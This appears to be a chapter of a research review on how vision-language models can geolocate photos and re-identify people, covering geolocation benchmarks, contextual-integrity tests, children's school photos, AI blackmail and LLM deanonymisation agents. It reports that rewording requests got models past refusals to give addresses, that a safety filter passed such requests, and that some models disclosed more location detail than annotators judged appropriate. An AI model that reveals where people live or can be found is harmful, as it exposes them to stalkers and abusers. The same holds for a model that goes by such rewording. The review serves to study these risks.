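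In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four datasets and found that accuracy depended heavily on the type of picture. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on another kind of image. Older tests may also have understated what models can do. Luo and colleagues note that many used low-resolution Google Street View images, which contain less readable detail than a phone photo.

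### Newer models

*Not Where You Think* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini with an attack method called GeoTrace. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of images within 1 kilometre of the true location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%.

Half of Gemini 3 Flash's answers were within 9.2 kilometres of the true location, but its mean error was 521 kilometres because a few answers were on the wrong side of the world. The median of 9.2 kilometres better describes the usual case, but a user may not be able to tell which answers are wildly wrong.

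These results don't show how much models have improved since DoxBench, because the photos and methods were different. GPT-5 mini's median error of 28.9 kilometres is far larger than GPT-5's in DoxBench, but DoxBench covers only one state, and its error figures exclude photos for which a model gave no answer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini are also the cheaper models in their families, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the best current models can probably locate more photos than these figures suggest.

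### What captions add

People rarely post a photo without any text. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) measured how captions affect a model's ability to locate a photo, using 1,080 Google Street View images from South Korea. The KoreaGEO images are divided equally among four kinds of area: Seoul, regional centres such as Busan, satellite cities around Seoul, and smaller towns and rural counties. Each group covers nine types of place, including homes, shops and tourist sights.

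Ten models from April 2025 each tried to locate every image three times, first from the image alone, then with a caption like an everyday social media post, and finally with a caption that revealed the place or its surroundings, as a check-in post does. OpenAI's o3 wrote the captions, and native Korean speakers mistook 63% of a sample of them for human writing.

Given only the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, placing 15.9% of images within 1 kilometre and 3.5% within 100 metres. Adding the everyday captions raised its share within 1 kilometre only slightly, to 16.6%. The captions raised o3's share from 9.9% to 13.9% but lowered GPT-4o's from 7.6% to 5.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a vague phrase, such as a mention of a convenience store near a subway, leads a model to look for a match in the wrong details.

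The revealing captions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 56.5% within 1 kilometre and 98.0% within 20 kilometres. They also helped weak models. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, rose from 3.1% to 21.9% within 1 kilometre, which was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had done without those captions.

Much of this gain may come from the caption alone. The researchers did not test captions without images, so it isn't clear how much the photo contributed once the caption named the area. Even with a revealing caption, no model placed more than 9.2% of images within 100 metres, probably because models recall coordinates imprecisely. These scores understate the exposure, because a person who reads the name of a café in a caption can look it up on a map. Hiding a shop sign in the photo is therefore pointless if the caption names the shop.

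KoreaGEO also confirms that models' accuracy on landmarks is a poor guide to their accuracy on homes. At error limits of up to 1 kilometre, the models located tourist sights and landmarks best, and residential areas and natural scenery worst. Within 20 kilometres, they located 37.4% of urban scenes and 13.6% of rural ones. They located a slightly higher share of indoor images than outdoor ones (37.4% against 33.1%), which Wang and colleagues attribute to more text and steadier light. But indoor images on Street View probably show businesses more often than living rooms, so the result is weak evidence about photos taken at home.

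### Why so many answers are Seoul

When the models were wrong about a Korean city, they often answered Seoul. This inflates some of their scores, because a quarter of the images come from Seoul. A program that always answered with the centre of Seoul would place about 25% of all images within 20 kilometres. With the image alone, Llama 3.2 90B scored 28.1% at that distance and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 28.8%, only slightly better than always guessing Seoul.

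Wang and colleagues measured how concentrated each model's answers were with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers naming city i. A model that always named the same city would have an entropy of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entropy was 5.06, the same as if it had spread its answers evenly over 33 cities (2^5.06). Qwen2-VL-72B's was 1.91, equivalent to about four cities.

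This tendency gives residents of small towns some protection, since a model may place their photos in the capital. But if somebody acts on that answer, the person harmed is a stranger in Seoul. A model that guesses Seoul when its confidence is low will also give that answer for many photos taken elsewhere, so an answer that names a small town is probably better evidence than one that names Seoul.

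### When a model should give a location

Many requests to locate a photo are harmless, but some should get a less exact answer than the model could give. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models can tell the difference. Contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Someone who posts a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas probably doesn't mind others knowing where they took it, but people photographed at a protest may mind very much.

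The researchers selected 1,200 photos from public collections, most of them showing people. Human annotators answered seven questions about each photo. The first six covered details including how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer seemed to want to share the location, and whether a face was visible. The last question was how much a model should reveal, with three options: the continent at most, the country or city, or the exact place. Under the guidelines, annotators had to choose the first option for photos of children, unlawful acts or politically sensitive events. On 200 photos that two people labelled separately, agreement on the last question was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

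The models then answered an open-ended question about each photo. The table shows how often their answers were more specific than the annotators thought appropriate, less specific, or as specific as they expected.

| Model | Too specific | Too vague | As expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
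| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |

The last column hardly varies, although the models behaved very differently. When they were wrong, GPT-5 usually revealed too much and Claude Sonnet 4 usually revealed too little. Neither adjusted its answers well to the photo. The annotators wanted an exact location for a little under 40% of the photos, so a model that always gave one would have scored only about ten points below o3, the best model in the test.

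The models were asked to choose a level of detail that suited the picture. Yet for photos where the annotators wanted no location at all, GPT-5 gave at least the country 83.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 20.4% of the time.

When Yang and colleagues asked for more detail over several turns, GPT-5's rate of overly specific answers rose to 57.5% and o3's to 60.4%. Part of the rise comes from the models following the request, since the follow-ups asked for a best guess at the exact place, but a curious user would ask for the same thing.

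The models seem better at judging how much detail to give than at acting on that judgment. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 judged the photographer's intentions correctly 84.5% of the time. It chose the right level of detail 64.7% of the time, compared with 45.3% in open answers. The multiple-choice scores are somewhat inflated because those prompts included a summary of the annotators' guidelines.

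All these rates depend on the labels, and the annotators had to guess what the photographers wanted. The rule about political events is also debatable. A journalist who wants to check whether a protest photo comes from Kyiv has a good reason to ask, but under this rule the model should not even name the country.

### Refusing everything or judging each photo

The simplest protection is for a model to refuse all requests to locate a photo, because it then doesn't have to infer what the photographer wanted or whether the user is telling the truth. But the model also wouldn't help a woman sorting her late father's holiday pictures find out where he had been. Grainge and colleagues list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the useful applications of locating photos.

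Rewording a request may also overcome some refusals. GPT-4o gave no usable address for most DoxBench photos, but when Luo and colleagues reworded the request, it gave one for 74% of the photos it had left unanswered. For Claude Opus 4, the equivalent figure was 94%. The new answers were fairly rough, with median errors of 15.5 and 21.3 kilometres respectively, so the models may have given no address at first partly because the photos were hard to locate.

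Another approach is to set one limit for everybody. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, studied moderators that control how much location detail a conversation may reveal, for example allowing the city but not the building. Models given suitable instructions could detect leaks of a country or city as well as specially trained models, but moderating finer details, such as the name of a restaurant, seemed to require training on labelled examples. A fixed limit at city level would protect someone's home, but it would also stop a model from naming the Eiffel Tower.

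Judging each photo avoids that problem in principle, but the model has to infer the photographer's wishes from the picture, and a cropped copy may no longer show the child or the protest that called for caution. The model also can't tell whether the user took the photo. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 three examples of good judgements about similar photos, its rate of overly specific answers fell by 24.9%. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test another method on four small open models. It compares this method with alternatives, including one that pushes a model's internal activity towards less disclosure regardless of the photo.

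Simpler safeguards did badly on DoxBench. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, consistently classed the requests as safe. Written privacy instructions made models refuse harmless requests, but the models still answered risky ones.

Revealing too much about a location is a more serious error than revealing too little. A user who gets a vague answer can usually find a restaurant some other way, but a family can't take back an address once a stalker has it. Claude Sonnet 4's excessive caution therefore seems preferable to GPT-5's openness, even though both met the annotators' expectations about equally often. A model could be less cautious at little risk by naming landmarks and public venues but giving only the city for residential streets. It would need to recognise only the type of place, not the photographer's intentions. This rule would still reveal the location of a protest outside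 a famous building, so sensitive events would need an exception.

*Nowhere to Hide?*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International and researchers from three universities, covers dangers beyond the lone stalker, including covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and social media companies making money from inferred locations. Several of these require less precision than finding a home. A company that sorts millions of users by city can tolerate errors that would stop a stalker from finding someone's home, so DoxBench's 564-metre test is little help in judging that use.

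The report, which the UK AI Security Institute funded, says that VLMs can locate "any given photo" with striking speed and accuracy. That is an overstatement, because the models Grainge and colleagues tested did poorly on generic street images. Privacy International is more convincing when it says that most people don't know an ordinary photo can reveal a location even after its GPS data has been removed. It calls for harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance, and points to gaps in accountability when a model reveals a location. Risk assessments would be comparable only if they specified the type of photo and the distance that counts as success. Otherwise a developer could test its model on generic street images and truthfully report a low risk.

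## School and family photos of children

In 2024 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch found 170 photos of identifiable Brazilian children in LAION-5B, the training set that overlaps with CommonPool. It found another 190 of Australian children (Human Rights Watch, *Australia*). The photos ranged from births to teenagers' school events.

Some of these children could be identified without a VLM because their names were in the caption or the image's web address. One Australian caption gave two children's full names, their ages and the name of their preschool, although there seemed to be nothing about them anywhere else online. In a Brazilian case, the caption and information embedded in the photo gave two siblings' names and the hospital where one was born.

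The counts don't show how common such photos are, because Human Rights Watch was looking for children from particular countries and does not describe its sample as random. It reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset's 5.85 billion images, or fewer than 5,850. Scaling up the 170 Brazilian photos would mean multiplying by at least a million, which gives more than three photos for every child in Brazil. That calculation would make sense only for a random sample, like the one Hong and colleagues used for CommonPool. The 170 and 190 are therefore minimums, and the true numbers are surely much higher.

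LAION, the German nonprofit that manages the dataset, removed the photos. LAION (2024) writes that Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links and that it removed every matching one, though only some led to private information about children. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* confirms the removal but counts children rather than links, 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian, since one photo can show several children. LAION also lets people who have the old version compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed.

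LAION argued that children and their guardians were responsible for removing such photos from the internet, and called removal the most effective protection. But many of these photos did not turn up in online searches, and schools or hired photographers had uploaded some of them. One came from a YouTube video that its maker had kept out of the site's search results.

### How a badge and a caption narrow the field

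Suppose the father in the kitchen example adds a caption with his daughter's first name, and her school has 420 pupils in seven year groups. The badge narrows the possible children from all those in the country to 420. A correct guess at her age leaves about 60, and about 30 of those are girls. Probably only one or two of them have her first name.

Hundreds of schools may use the same plain blue jumper as part of their uniform, but a crest with the school's name identifies one. A team name on a football shirt can be just as specific, and it also suggests where the child spends Saturday mornings. In a group photo, one legible badge reveals the school of every child pictured, including those from other families.

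Posts about a child's routines can show when the child will be at a place, as well as where it is. A post wishing a young athlete luck may give the child's full name, school and age, along with the time and place of the match. A contributor to Tes, a British magazine for teachers, therefore advises schools to post photos only after an event and to use only a first name. Details can also build up across posts that seem harmless separately, such as a photo of a birthday cake with a number on it in March and one of the child in uniform in September.

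Some children are at risk from a person who needs only the name of their school to find them. A violent parent who has lost contact with a child, for example, already knows her name and face. If he recognises her in a photo and her school badge is readable, leaving her name out of the caption doesn't protect her.

### What VLMs can do with a school photo

No published study appears to have tested whether VLMs can identify a child's school from a uniform, a badge or a photo of pupils. The closest evidence is on locating photos. *VeilLens* (Jin and Li, 2026) tested a way of protecting photos and used unprotected ones for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview placed 40.2% of the unprotected photos within half a kilometre of where they were taken. A circle of that radius covers about 0.8 square kilometres, which in most places would contain no more than a few schools. This helps to find a child's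 school only if the photo was taken near it, and the study's photos were not a sample of school photos.

Models may struggle to read the badge itself. In an ordinary phone photo taken from two metres away, letters 4 millimetres high would be about 6 pixels tall, too small for most models in Vohra and Xu's tests to read reliably. The lettering could therefore be unreadable in a full-length photo on the doorstep, especially if a social network shrinks the photo. But letters 5 centimetres high in a team name would still be about 30 pixels tall from five metres.

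If the lettering on a school crest is unreadable, a model would have to recognise the crest by its shape and colours. It may have learned the crests of famous schools, but an ordinary primary school's crest probably appeared rarely in its training data. A model with image search might find the crest on the school's website. Researchers could test this by photographing uniforms on mannequins instead of children.

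In *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), language models rated how risky parents' written posts about children were. Those ratings don't show what a model could learn from a photo posted with the text.

### How often parents and schools share such details

Researchers call parents' sharing of photos and information about their children "sharenting". Most studies of it rely on what parents report, but for *Sharing images of children on social media*, Baxter and Czarnecka coded 5,253 Instagram posts that ten popular British motherhood influencers published between August 2020 and July 2021. About three quarters of the posts (3,917) showed a child.

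The table shows what personal data those 3,917 posts gave about the children.

| Personal data | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,446 | 62.4% |
| Name only | 1,191 | 30.4% |
| Age only | 128 | 3.3% |
| Name and age | 114 | 2.9% |
| Location, alone or with a name or age | 39 | 1.0% |

In Baxter and Czarnecka's table, the combinations that include a name add up to a third of the posts with a child. They give the figure as 20% in their discussion, which doesn't match the table. In the posts, 70% of the children had their full face visible, and only 11% had their face hidden or blurred.

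The 1% figure for location may leave out posts that gave clues to where the children lived or went to school. Baxter and Czarnecka had no category for schools, uniforms, badges or routines, so a post with a readable crest could have counted as containing no personal data. About three quarters of the children looked four or younger, so many would not have had a uniform yet. The influencers are also not typical parents. Each had between 36,500 and 845,000 followers, and nearly half of their posts with children were sponsored.

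Baxter and Czarnecka also asked the influencers how often they posted pictures of their children, and judged that only four of the nine who answered had estimated it accurately. The comparison is flawed because it converted days per week into a percentage and compared that with the share of posts that showed a child, which is a different quantity. One influencer reported two to three days a week and was marked as inaccurate, though she had published 89 posts with a child in a year, or 1.7 a week. Baxter and Czarnecka marked another as accurate when she reported four to six days a week, though she had published fewer than three such posts a week. The question also covered the two years before the 2023 survey, which barely overlap with the period of the posts. Observation is still the better way to measure what parents share, but these answers don't show that the influencers misjudged how often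 they posted their children.

Surveys of ordinary parents disagree about how many share at all. *Harmful Sharenting in the UK*, a brief from the ProTechThem research project led by the University of Southampton, reports that 45% of UK parents do. *Sharenting Research*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, reports about three in four among Irish and French parents who use online platforms. Its survey included WhatsApp, and most parents shared only with a restricted audience, such as relatives. A photo in a family chat exposes a child far less than one on a public Instagram page, so a single percentage for "sharing" is a poor measure of the risk.

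Schools publish photos of children on a larger scale. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study* (2022), Joshua Rosenberg and colleagues examined about 18 million public Facebook posts by US schools and districts from 2005 to 2020. From a random sample, they estimated that 4.9 million posts contained identifiable images of students and that 726,000 of these gave a student's first and last name. These estimates count posts rather than children. On a school's own page, the account name also identifies the school, so cropping the badge out of a photo does not hide which school it is.

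### What harm the surveys measure

ProTechThem surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,013 UK parents. One in six said their child had experienced an incident such as cyberbullying, identity fraud, a privacy breach or contact from a stranger. It is unclear from the brief whether this is one in six of all the parents (about 170) or one in six of the 45% who share (about 76).

More frequent sharing and weaker security measures were associated with more reported incidents, but a survey like this can't prove that the sharing caused them. Families who post often may spend more time online, and their children may have their own accounts. Classmates can bully a child online without seeing any photos the parents posted. The figures are also the parents' own reports, and a parent may never learn that a stranger has contacted a child. The claim that the research has "proven" a direct link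 between sharenting and cybercrimes against children, which appears in a caption in the University of Southampton's *Researchers campaign to raise awareness of ‘sharenting’ dangers* (2025), is therefore too strong.

Among parents who shared, 82.7% set their accounts to private, but the rate of reported incidents did not differ significantly between private and public accounts. One plausible reason, given by Pamela Ugwudike, who led the research, is that the friends of anyone a parent tags in a private post can see the photo, copy it and share it again. In *‘Only people we’re friends with can see the posts’*, Ugwudike, Roth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 parents about such risks. The survey could also easily have missed a sizeable benefit of private accounts, because so few parents used public ones. If 45% of 1,013 parents share and 17.3% of those use public accounts, that is only about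 79 parents, of whom about 13 would have reported an incident at a rate of one in six.

*Online sharenting* (Lavorgna, Tartari and Ugwudike, 2023), an earlier and more cautious paper by members of the same project, examined cases in which sharing had led to crimes against children. It found a gap between the risks reported in the media and actual victimisation. None of these studies measured how often a stranger identified a child from a badge or another detail in a photo.

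### Blackmail and the UK advice to schools

On 8 May 2026 British child safety experts and the National Crime Agency recommended that schools remove identifiable pictures of pupils from their websites and social media, or consider not using them at all (Internet Watch Foundation, *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows*, 2026). Criminals had taken pictures from a secondary school's website, used AI to turn them into sexual abuse images and demanded money from the school. The foundation's analysts confirmed about 150 such images and added their digital fingerprints to a list that technology companies use to block the images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety* (2026).

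This crime requires an image generator and a usable picture of a child. The blackmailers took the pictures from the school's website, so they already knew the school, and they did not need a VLM to identify anyone. Classmates who make fake sexual images also know whom they are targeting. At least 85 girls in Brazil reported such harassment by classmates, who had used photos from the girls' social media profiles. The creation of synthetic abuse images is therefore a separate risk from a stranger learning a child's name or school, and either can happen without the other.

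The UK Online Harms Early Warning Working Group's *Protecting your setting's images from AI manipulation and abuse* asks schools to consider whether they need pictures of children at all. If they do, it suggests avoiding full names and photographing pupils from a distance or over the shoulder. It also recommends sharing images in closed groups, lowering their resolution, and removing metadata such as timestamps, which can reveal when a team trains.

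Some of these measures help against only one of the two harms. Removing names and metadata makes a child harder to identify but doesn't stop a blackmailer from using the child's face. Photographing a pupil from behind hides the face but may show a surname on a sports shirt. Closed groups help against both harms, as long as members don't copy the pictures elsewhere. The working group also mentions looked-after children (those in local authority care), who can be in serious danger if a photo reveals their location, even if nobody alters the picture.

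It is hard to tell how common the blackmail is. The UK Safer Internet Centre said in May that such incidents did not yet appear widespread. That month, nearly a quarter of 250 teachers surveyed said the problem had already affected their school, according to The Independent's *UK schools blackmailed with sexualised AI deepfakes of pupils, experts warn* (2026). In June, 49% of 500 headteachers reported an incident in a survey for Aidos, a company that sells software for altering pupils' faces in photos. Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*, explains that the question covered any misuse or manipulation of a pupil's image as well as blackmail, so a cruel joke made from a classmate's photo would count.

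The law firm Browne Jacobson, which advises more than 1,300 British schools, had received a surge of questions by mid-June but had not yet had to help a school that was being threatened, according to Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online* (2026). The firm's experience fits the Safer Internet Centre's assessment better than the surveys do. Fake sexual images of children are nevertheless becoming more common. Under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a British service. In the first half of 2026, analysts confirmed that 268 of these reports with suspected fakes contained abuse material, compared with 221 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures don't show how many of the fakes were made from school or family photos.

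### Why schools still publish photos

Schools use photos to celebrate pupils' achievements, keep parents involved and show prospective families what the school is like. In the survey reported in Aidos' *In Plain Sight* (2026), 94% of headteachers said photography matters to their school's culture, identity and reputation, while 54% were considering removing identifiable photos altogether. Claire Archibald, a legal director at Browne Jacobson, argued against a "sweeping removal of all imagery" and said schools should think about why they use each picture instead of publishing from habit.

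Schools have responded in different ways. A school in Liphook, Hampshire, removed identifiable images of children from its website and social media in September, according to the Alton Herald's *Liphook school removes children’s photos over online safety fears* (2026). Cedars Upper School in Bedfordshire tends to photograph its younger pupils from behind or over the shoulder while they work. These photos still show what happens in a classroom, though parents may be less pleased with a picture that doesn't show their child's face.

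Parental consent isn't enough, because many parents gave it before anyone had warned them about AI. Fewer than half of the headteachers in the Aidos survey said their consent process addresses AI-generated fakes. The working group recommends renewing consent regularly, for example every year, and asking children too if they are old enough. Otherwise, children may have little say. Australia bars under-16s from having social media accounts, but schools there often post their names and pictures, as the University of Wollongong's *New guidelines to help schools protect children’s digital privacy* points out.

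Sharing most school photos on a page only parents can see would keep much of the benefit and expose the children to far fewer strangers. Such a page would not attract new families, but a school can do that with pictures of its buildings and pupils' work, or with photos in which no child is recognisable. Publicly posting a child's face with their full name is hardest to justify, because it makes both harms easier and the school could celebrate a prize using only the child's first name.

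## Linking a face, name or place to a personal profile

A school that posts a child's photo with her full name links her face to her name. Most photos reveal less, so a stranger has to combine several details and look for a matching record elsewhere. He can calculate how much those details reduce the number of possible people, but that doesn't confirm that the record he finds belongs to the right person.

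### How many bits single someone out

One bit of information halves the number of people a photo could show, so singling out one person among the eight billion alive takes about 33 bits (log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9). If a photo reveals a child's city, then her school and finally her class, each detail further narrows the group of people she could be.

| Known so far | People left | Bits gained | Bits still needed |
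|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 billion | 0 | 33 |
| City | 1 million | 13 | 20 |
| School | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Class | 30 | 5 | 5 |

Her first name or birthday could supply the last 5 bits. A detail shared by a fraction *p* of the remaining people gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a birthday without the year (one in 365) gives 8.5. Although this is more than 5 bits, there is still about an 8% chance that someone else in her class of 30 has the same birthday.

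It is tempting to add up the bits for every detail in a photo, but the sum is right only if the details are independent. On its own, the city gives 13 bits. The school on its own gives 23, because it cuts eight billion people to 1,000. Together that would make 36 bits, three more than anyone needs, and would leave an eighth of a person. In fact 1,000 people are left. Nearly all the pupils live in the city, so someone who knows the school learns almost nothing more from the city. The correct sum is

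bits(A and B) = bits(A) + bits(B, given A)

Other details overlap only partly. If one person in 10,000 worldwide owns a local team's football shirt, the shirt alone gives about 13 bits. But if one child in ten in that city owns it, the shirt adds only 3.3 bits for someone who already knows the city. Details can also give more information together than separately. If one person in eight has grey hair, grey hair normally gives 3 bits, but at a school of 1,000 people it may narrow the group to four teachers, giving about 8 bits.

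*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that 87% of people in the United States have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender. This is plausible because singling out one of 10,000 residents of a ZIP code takes 13.3 bits of information, and a birth date within the past 80 years plus gender gives up to 15.8.

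### From a detail to a record

Even if the details in a photo together fit only one person, a stranger still has to find candidates in a collection that includes that person, such as a face gallery, a school's website or a voter list. He then has to confirm one candidate with evidence that doesn't fit the others. He can't add facts that weren't in the photo, such as an address, until he has done this. I-XRAY automated all of these steps, while Tony Abbott's booking reference and surname gave direct access to his record without a search for candidates.

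False links can arise at any point. If the right person isn't in the collection, the best candidate is somebody else, as in a face search. Evidence that seems to confirm a candidate may fit other people equally well, such as a cousin with the same surname and town. Even the right person's record may contain a former address or a relative's phone number.

As in I-XRAY, an early mistake carries over to the later steps. If the girl in the photo is wearing a cousin's old school jumper, the badge narrows the search to 1,000 children at the wrong school, and one of them may still match her first name and apparent age.

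### Faces and Facebook profiles

Face recognition could link strangers to online profiles long before chatbots could interpret photos. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes three experiments from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers had presented an early version of this work in 2011.

In one experiment, researchers collected 5,818 profiles from a dating site in a North American city. The members used pseudonyms but showed their faces. Software compared these faces with the main profile photos of Facebook users who seemed to live in the same city. It compared more than 500 million pairs in about 15 hours. Human graders took 14 seconds per pair, so they would have needed almost 2 million hours for the same job.

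Graders then judged only the best match for each dating profile. In 369 cases (6.3%), at least two thirds of them thought the photos definitely or probably showed the same person. A simple majority thought so in 610 cases (10.5%), and Acquisti and colleagues conclude that a stranger could identify about one member in ten.

The 10.5% may include lookalikes, because nobody could check the matches against the members' real names. Agreement among the graders was also only moderate (0.40, where 1 is perfect). But the method missed people too, because the software found no face in 859 of the dating profiles and some members were probably not among the Facebook users.

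In another experiment, 93 people at a campus building each sat for three webcam pictures. Software compared the pictures with about 353,000 faces from the college's Facebook network and took about three seconds to return the ten best matches for each person. In 29 cases (31%), three graders all agreed that one of the ten showed the participant. One man had predicted that his privacy settings would keep him hidden, but the software found him in a photo on a friend's profile.

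The conditions made identification easier. Participants faced the camera in good light, and the software only had to include the right face among ten candidates for a person to check. Knowing the campus helped even more, because it narrowed the search to the network's 27,371 profiles. Choosing among those takes less than 15 bits of information, so the location had already supplied more than half of the 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world. Acquisti and colleagues warn that false matches increase as the set of faces grows.

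In the last experiment, Acquisti and colleagues tried to infer personal details about people whom the software had already identified. They invited 29 of the campus participants, and 18 responded. The researchers inferred five interests from each person's Facebook profile, and on average 3.7 were right. They also predicted the first five digits of each participant's Social Security number from their date and place of birth. They were right within two attempts for three of the 18, whereas two random guesses would be right for about one person in 36,000.

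Only correctly identified people took part, so these figures leave out the harm from a wrong face match, which would attach one person's interests and number to another. The researchers' demonstration phone app ran that risk because it accepted the best-scoring face and, if a people-search service listed several people with the same name, picked one in the state where the phone was.

### Children's photos and voter records

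A voter list can link a parent's name to a child's home address. In *Children Seen But Not Heard*, Minkus, Liu and Ross (2015) studied 2,383 adult Facebook users in a suburban city on the US East Coast, selected from about 25,000 likely residents. Among other conditions, each user had to have a unique name that matched exactly one entry in the city's voter list. Because the sample contains only matches, it cannot be used to estimate how often Facebook users match a voter record.

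Minkus and colleagues studied 1,089 Instagram accounts that used hashtags popular with parents. Their software looked at up to 20 recent public photos per account and flagged those that seemed to show a child of seven or younger. It then searched the captions and comments for names and birthdays.

| Accounts that revealed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A child's photo | 807 (34%) | 1,089 (100%) |
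| A child's first name | 365 (15%) | 689 (63%) |
| A child's birthday | 50 (2%) | 292 (27%) |

On Facebook, 45 accounts revealed all three. For each of the 807 accounts with a child's photo, the voter record added a street address and the adult's birth date and party registration. The adult's surname also suggested the child's surname.

Nobody checked whether these profiles were right. The method assumed that adults post photos only of their own children, but a fair number of users over 60 posted photos of young children, probably their grandchildren. For those children, the voter list would give the grandparents' address and perhaps the wrong surname. A name in a comment could also belong to somebody else in the conversation.

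The 100% for Instagram results from how the researchers chose the accounts. The figures for children's names and birthdays are more informative. Both were more common on Instagram, partly because posts there were public by default. But Instagram accounts were harder to link to a voter record, and therefore to an address, because many people used pseudonyms.

Much of what parents shared was not public. In a separate survey of 357 parents on Facebook, 82% said they had posted a photo of their child, 77% the child's name and 54% the birthday, and most restricted their posts to friends. The paper also states that only 10% had posted all three, which can't be right, because the other percentages mean that at least 13% must have done so.

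In 2015 this work required one program to estimate ages and another to find names. A current VLM could do both at once and might identify a child in a photo as a niece from the caption. Without such a clue, it couldn't determine whose child it was.

### Linking within a closed set

Sun and colleagues tested more than 50 VLMs with MultiPriv, their benchmark of invented people. Four of its nine tasks cover perception: recognising direct identifiers, recognising indirect ones, extracting private text, and marking where it appears. The other five cover linking, in which a model has to decide whether several images show the same person, infer one private detail from another, follow a longer chain of clues, assign details to the right person, and connect a text with a picture.

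According to the abstract, 60% of widely used VLMs can perform such reasoning "with up to 80% accuracy". The detailed results suggest this should read "at least 80%". Of the 18 models evaluated on the linking tasks, 11 (61%) scored 0.80 or more.

A score of 0.80 is an average over different tasks in English and Chinese, with partial credit for an incomplete chain of reasoning, so it doesn't mean that a model identified 80% of the people. Some of the tasks also appear to be small. The English scores for connecting texts with pictures are all multiples of 1/27, so there were probably 27 questions. If so, half the models got all but one right, and the task can hardly distinguish between good models.

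The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored slightly higher than the ordinary version (0.874 against 0.846). But GPT-5's score fell from 0.499 at its low reasoning setting to 0.103 at its high one, because it refused about 30% of the linking questions at the low setting and 68% at the high one. At the medium setting, it refused 56% of the questions in Chinese and 43% of those in English.

Identifying one of MultiPriv's 40 people takes only 5.3 bits of information, compared with 33 for identifying one person in the whole world, and the right person is always among the 40. On the open web, a model would also have to rule out namesakes, lookalikes and relatives, and there may be no page about the right person.

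*PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task with 50 invented photo albums averaging 733 pictures each. The systems received captions, readable text, times, rough locations and labels for recurring faces, but not the pictures themselves. They had to work out facts about the album's owner and name the other recurring people. A person's name might appear in a screenshot from March and their face in a photo of a dinner in May.

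The best system recovered about 61% of the facts about the owners. It found 48% of the other people's names and attached 56% of those names to the right face, so it correctly linked only about a quarter of these people. Describing a person's relationship to the owner was easier than identifying the person. A simpler system that did worse overall correctly described the relationship (as a friend or colleague, for example) for 92% of the people it had linked to the right face.

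Extra processing could make the links worse. When Yan and colleagues let one system summarise the album several times before answering, the share of facts it recovered about the owner rose from 40% to 48%, but its combined score for finding names and matching them to faces fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Each new summary could change which name the system assigned to which face.

Real albums would probably be even harder. Ten volunteers each examined 200 of their own photos and found readable text in a median of 17%, compared with 82% in the invented albums. They also listed 120 facts that their albums revealed about them, most of which depended on several photos, typically four.

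### Linking on the open web

Several 2026 studies tested linking without a short list of candidates. They used text or movement records rather than photos, but a VLM could extract similar details, such as a job, a town or a hobby, from someone's pictures.

Lermen and colleagues gave an AI system with web access the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The system named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. It cost between $1 and $4 per person. The researchers knew the right answers because all 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. These users therefore had little interest in staying anonymous, and they probably revealed more in their posts than others would.

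The system did less well on published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, where the publisher had already removed some details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, it named nine correctly and two wrongly, according to a manual check.

Movement records can also reveal who someone is. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), an AI agent named 19 people in 43 cases, 18 of them correctly. Full identification was possible in only 25 of the cases, so the agent succeeded in 72% of those. In two other cases, it found the right household but not the right resident. A photo that reveals someone's home could lead to the same ambiguity.

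In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people, removed direct identifiers and asked models to name each interviewee. The five best configurations were right about 47 to 48% of the time. When the right person appeared in the search results, models identified them more than 88% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the person.

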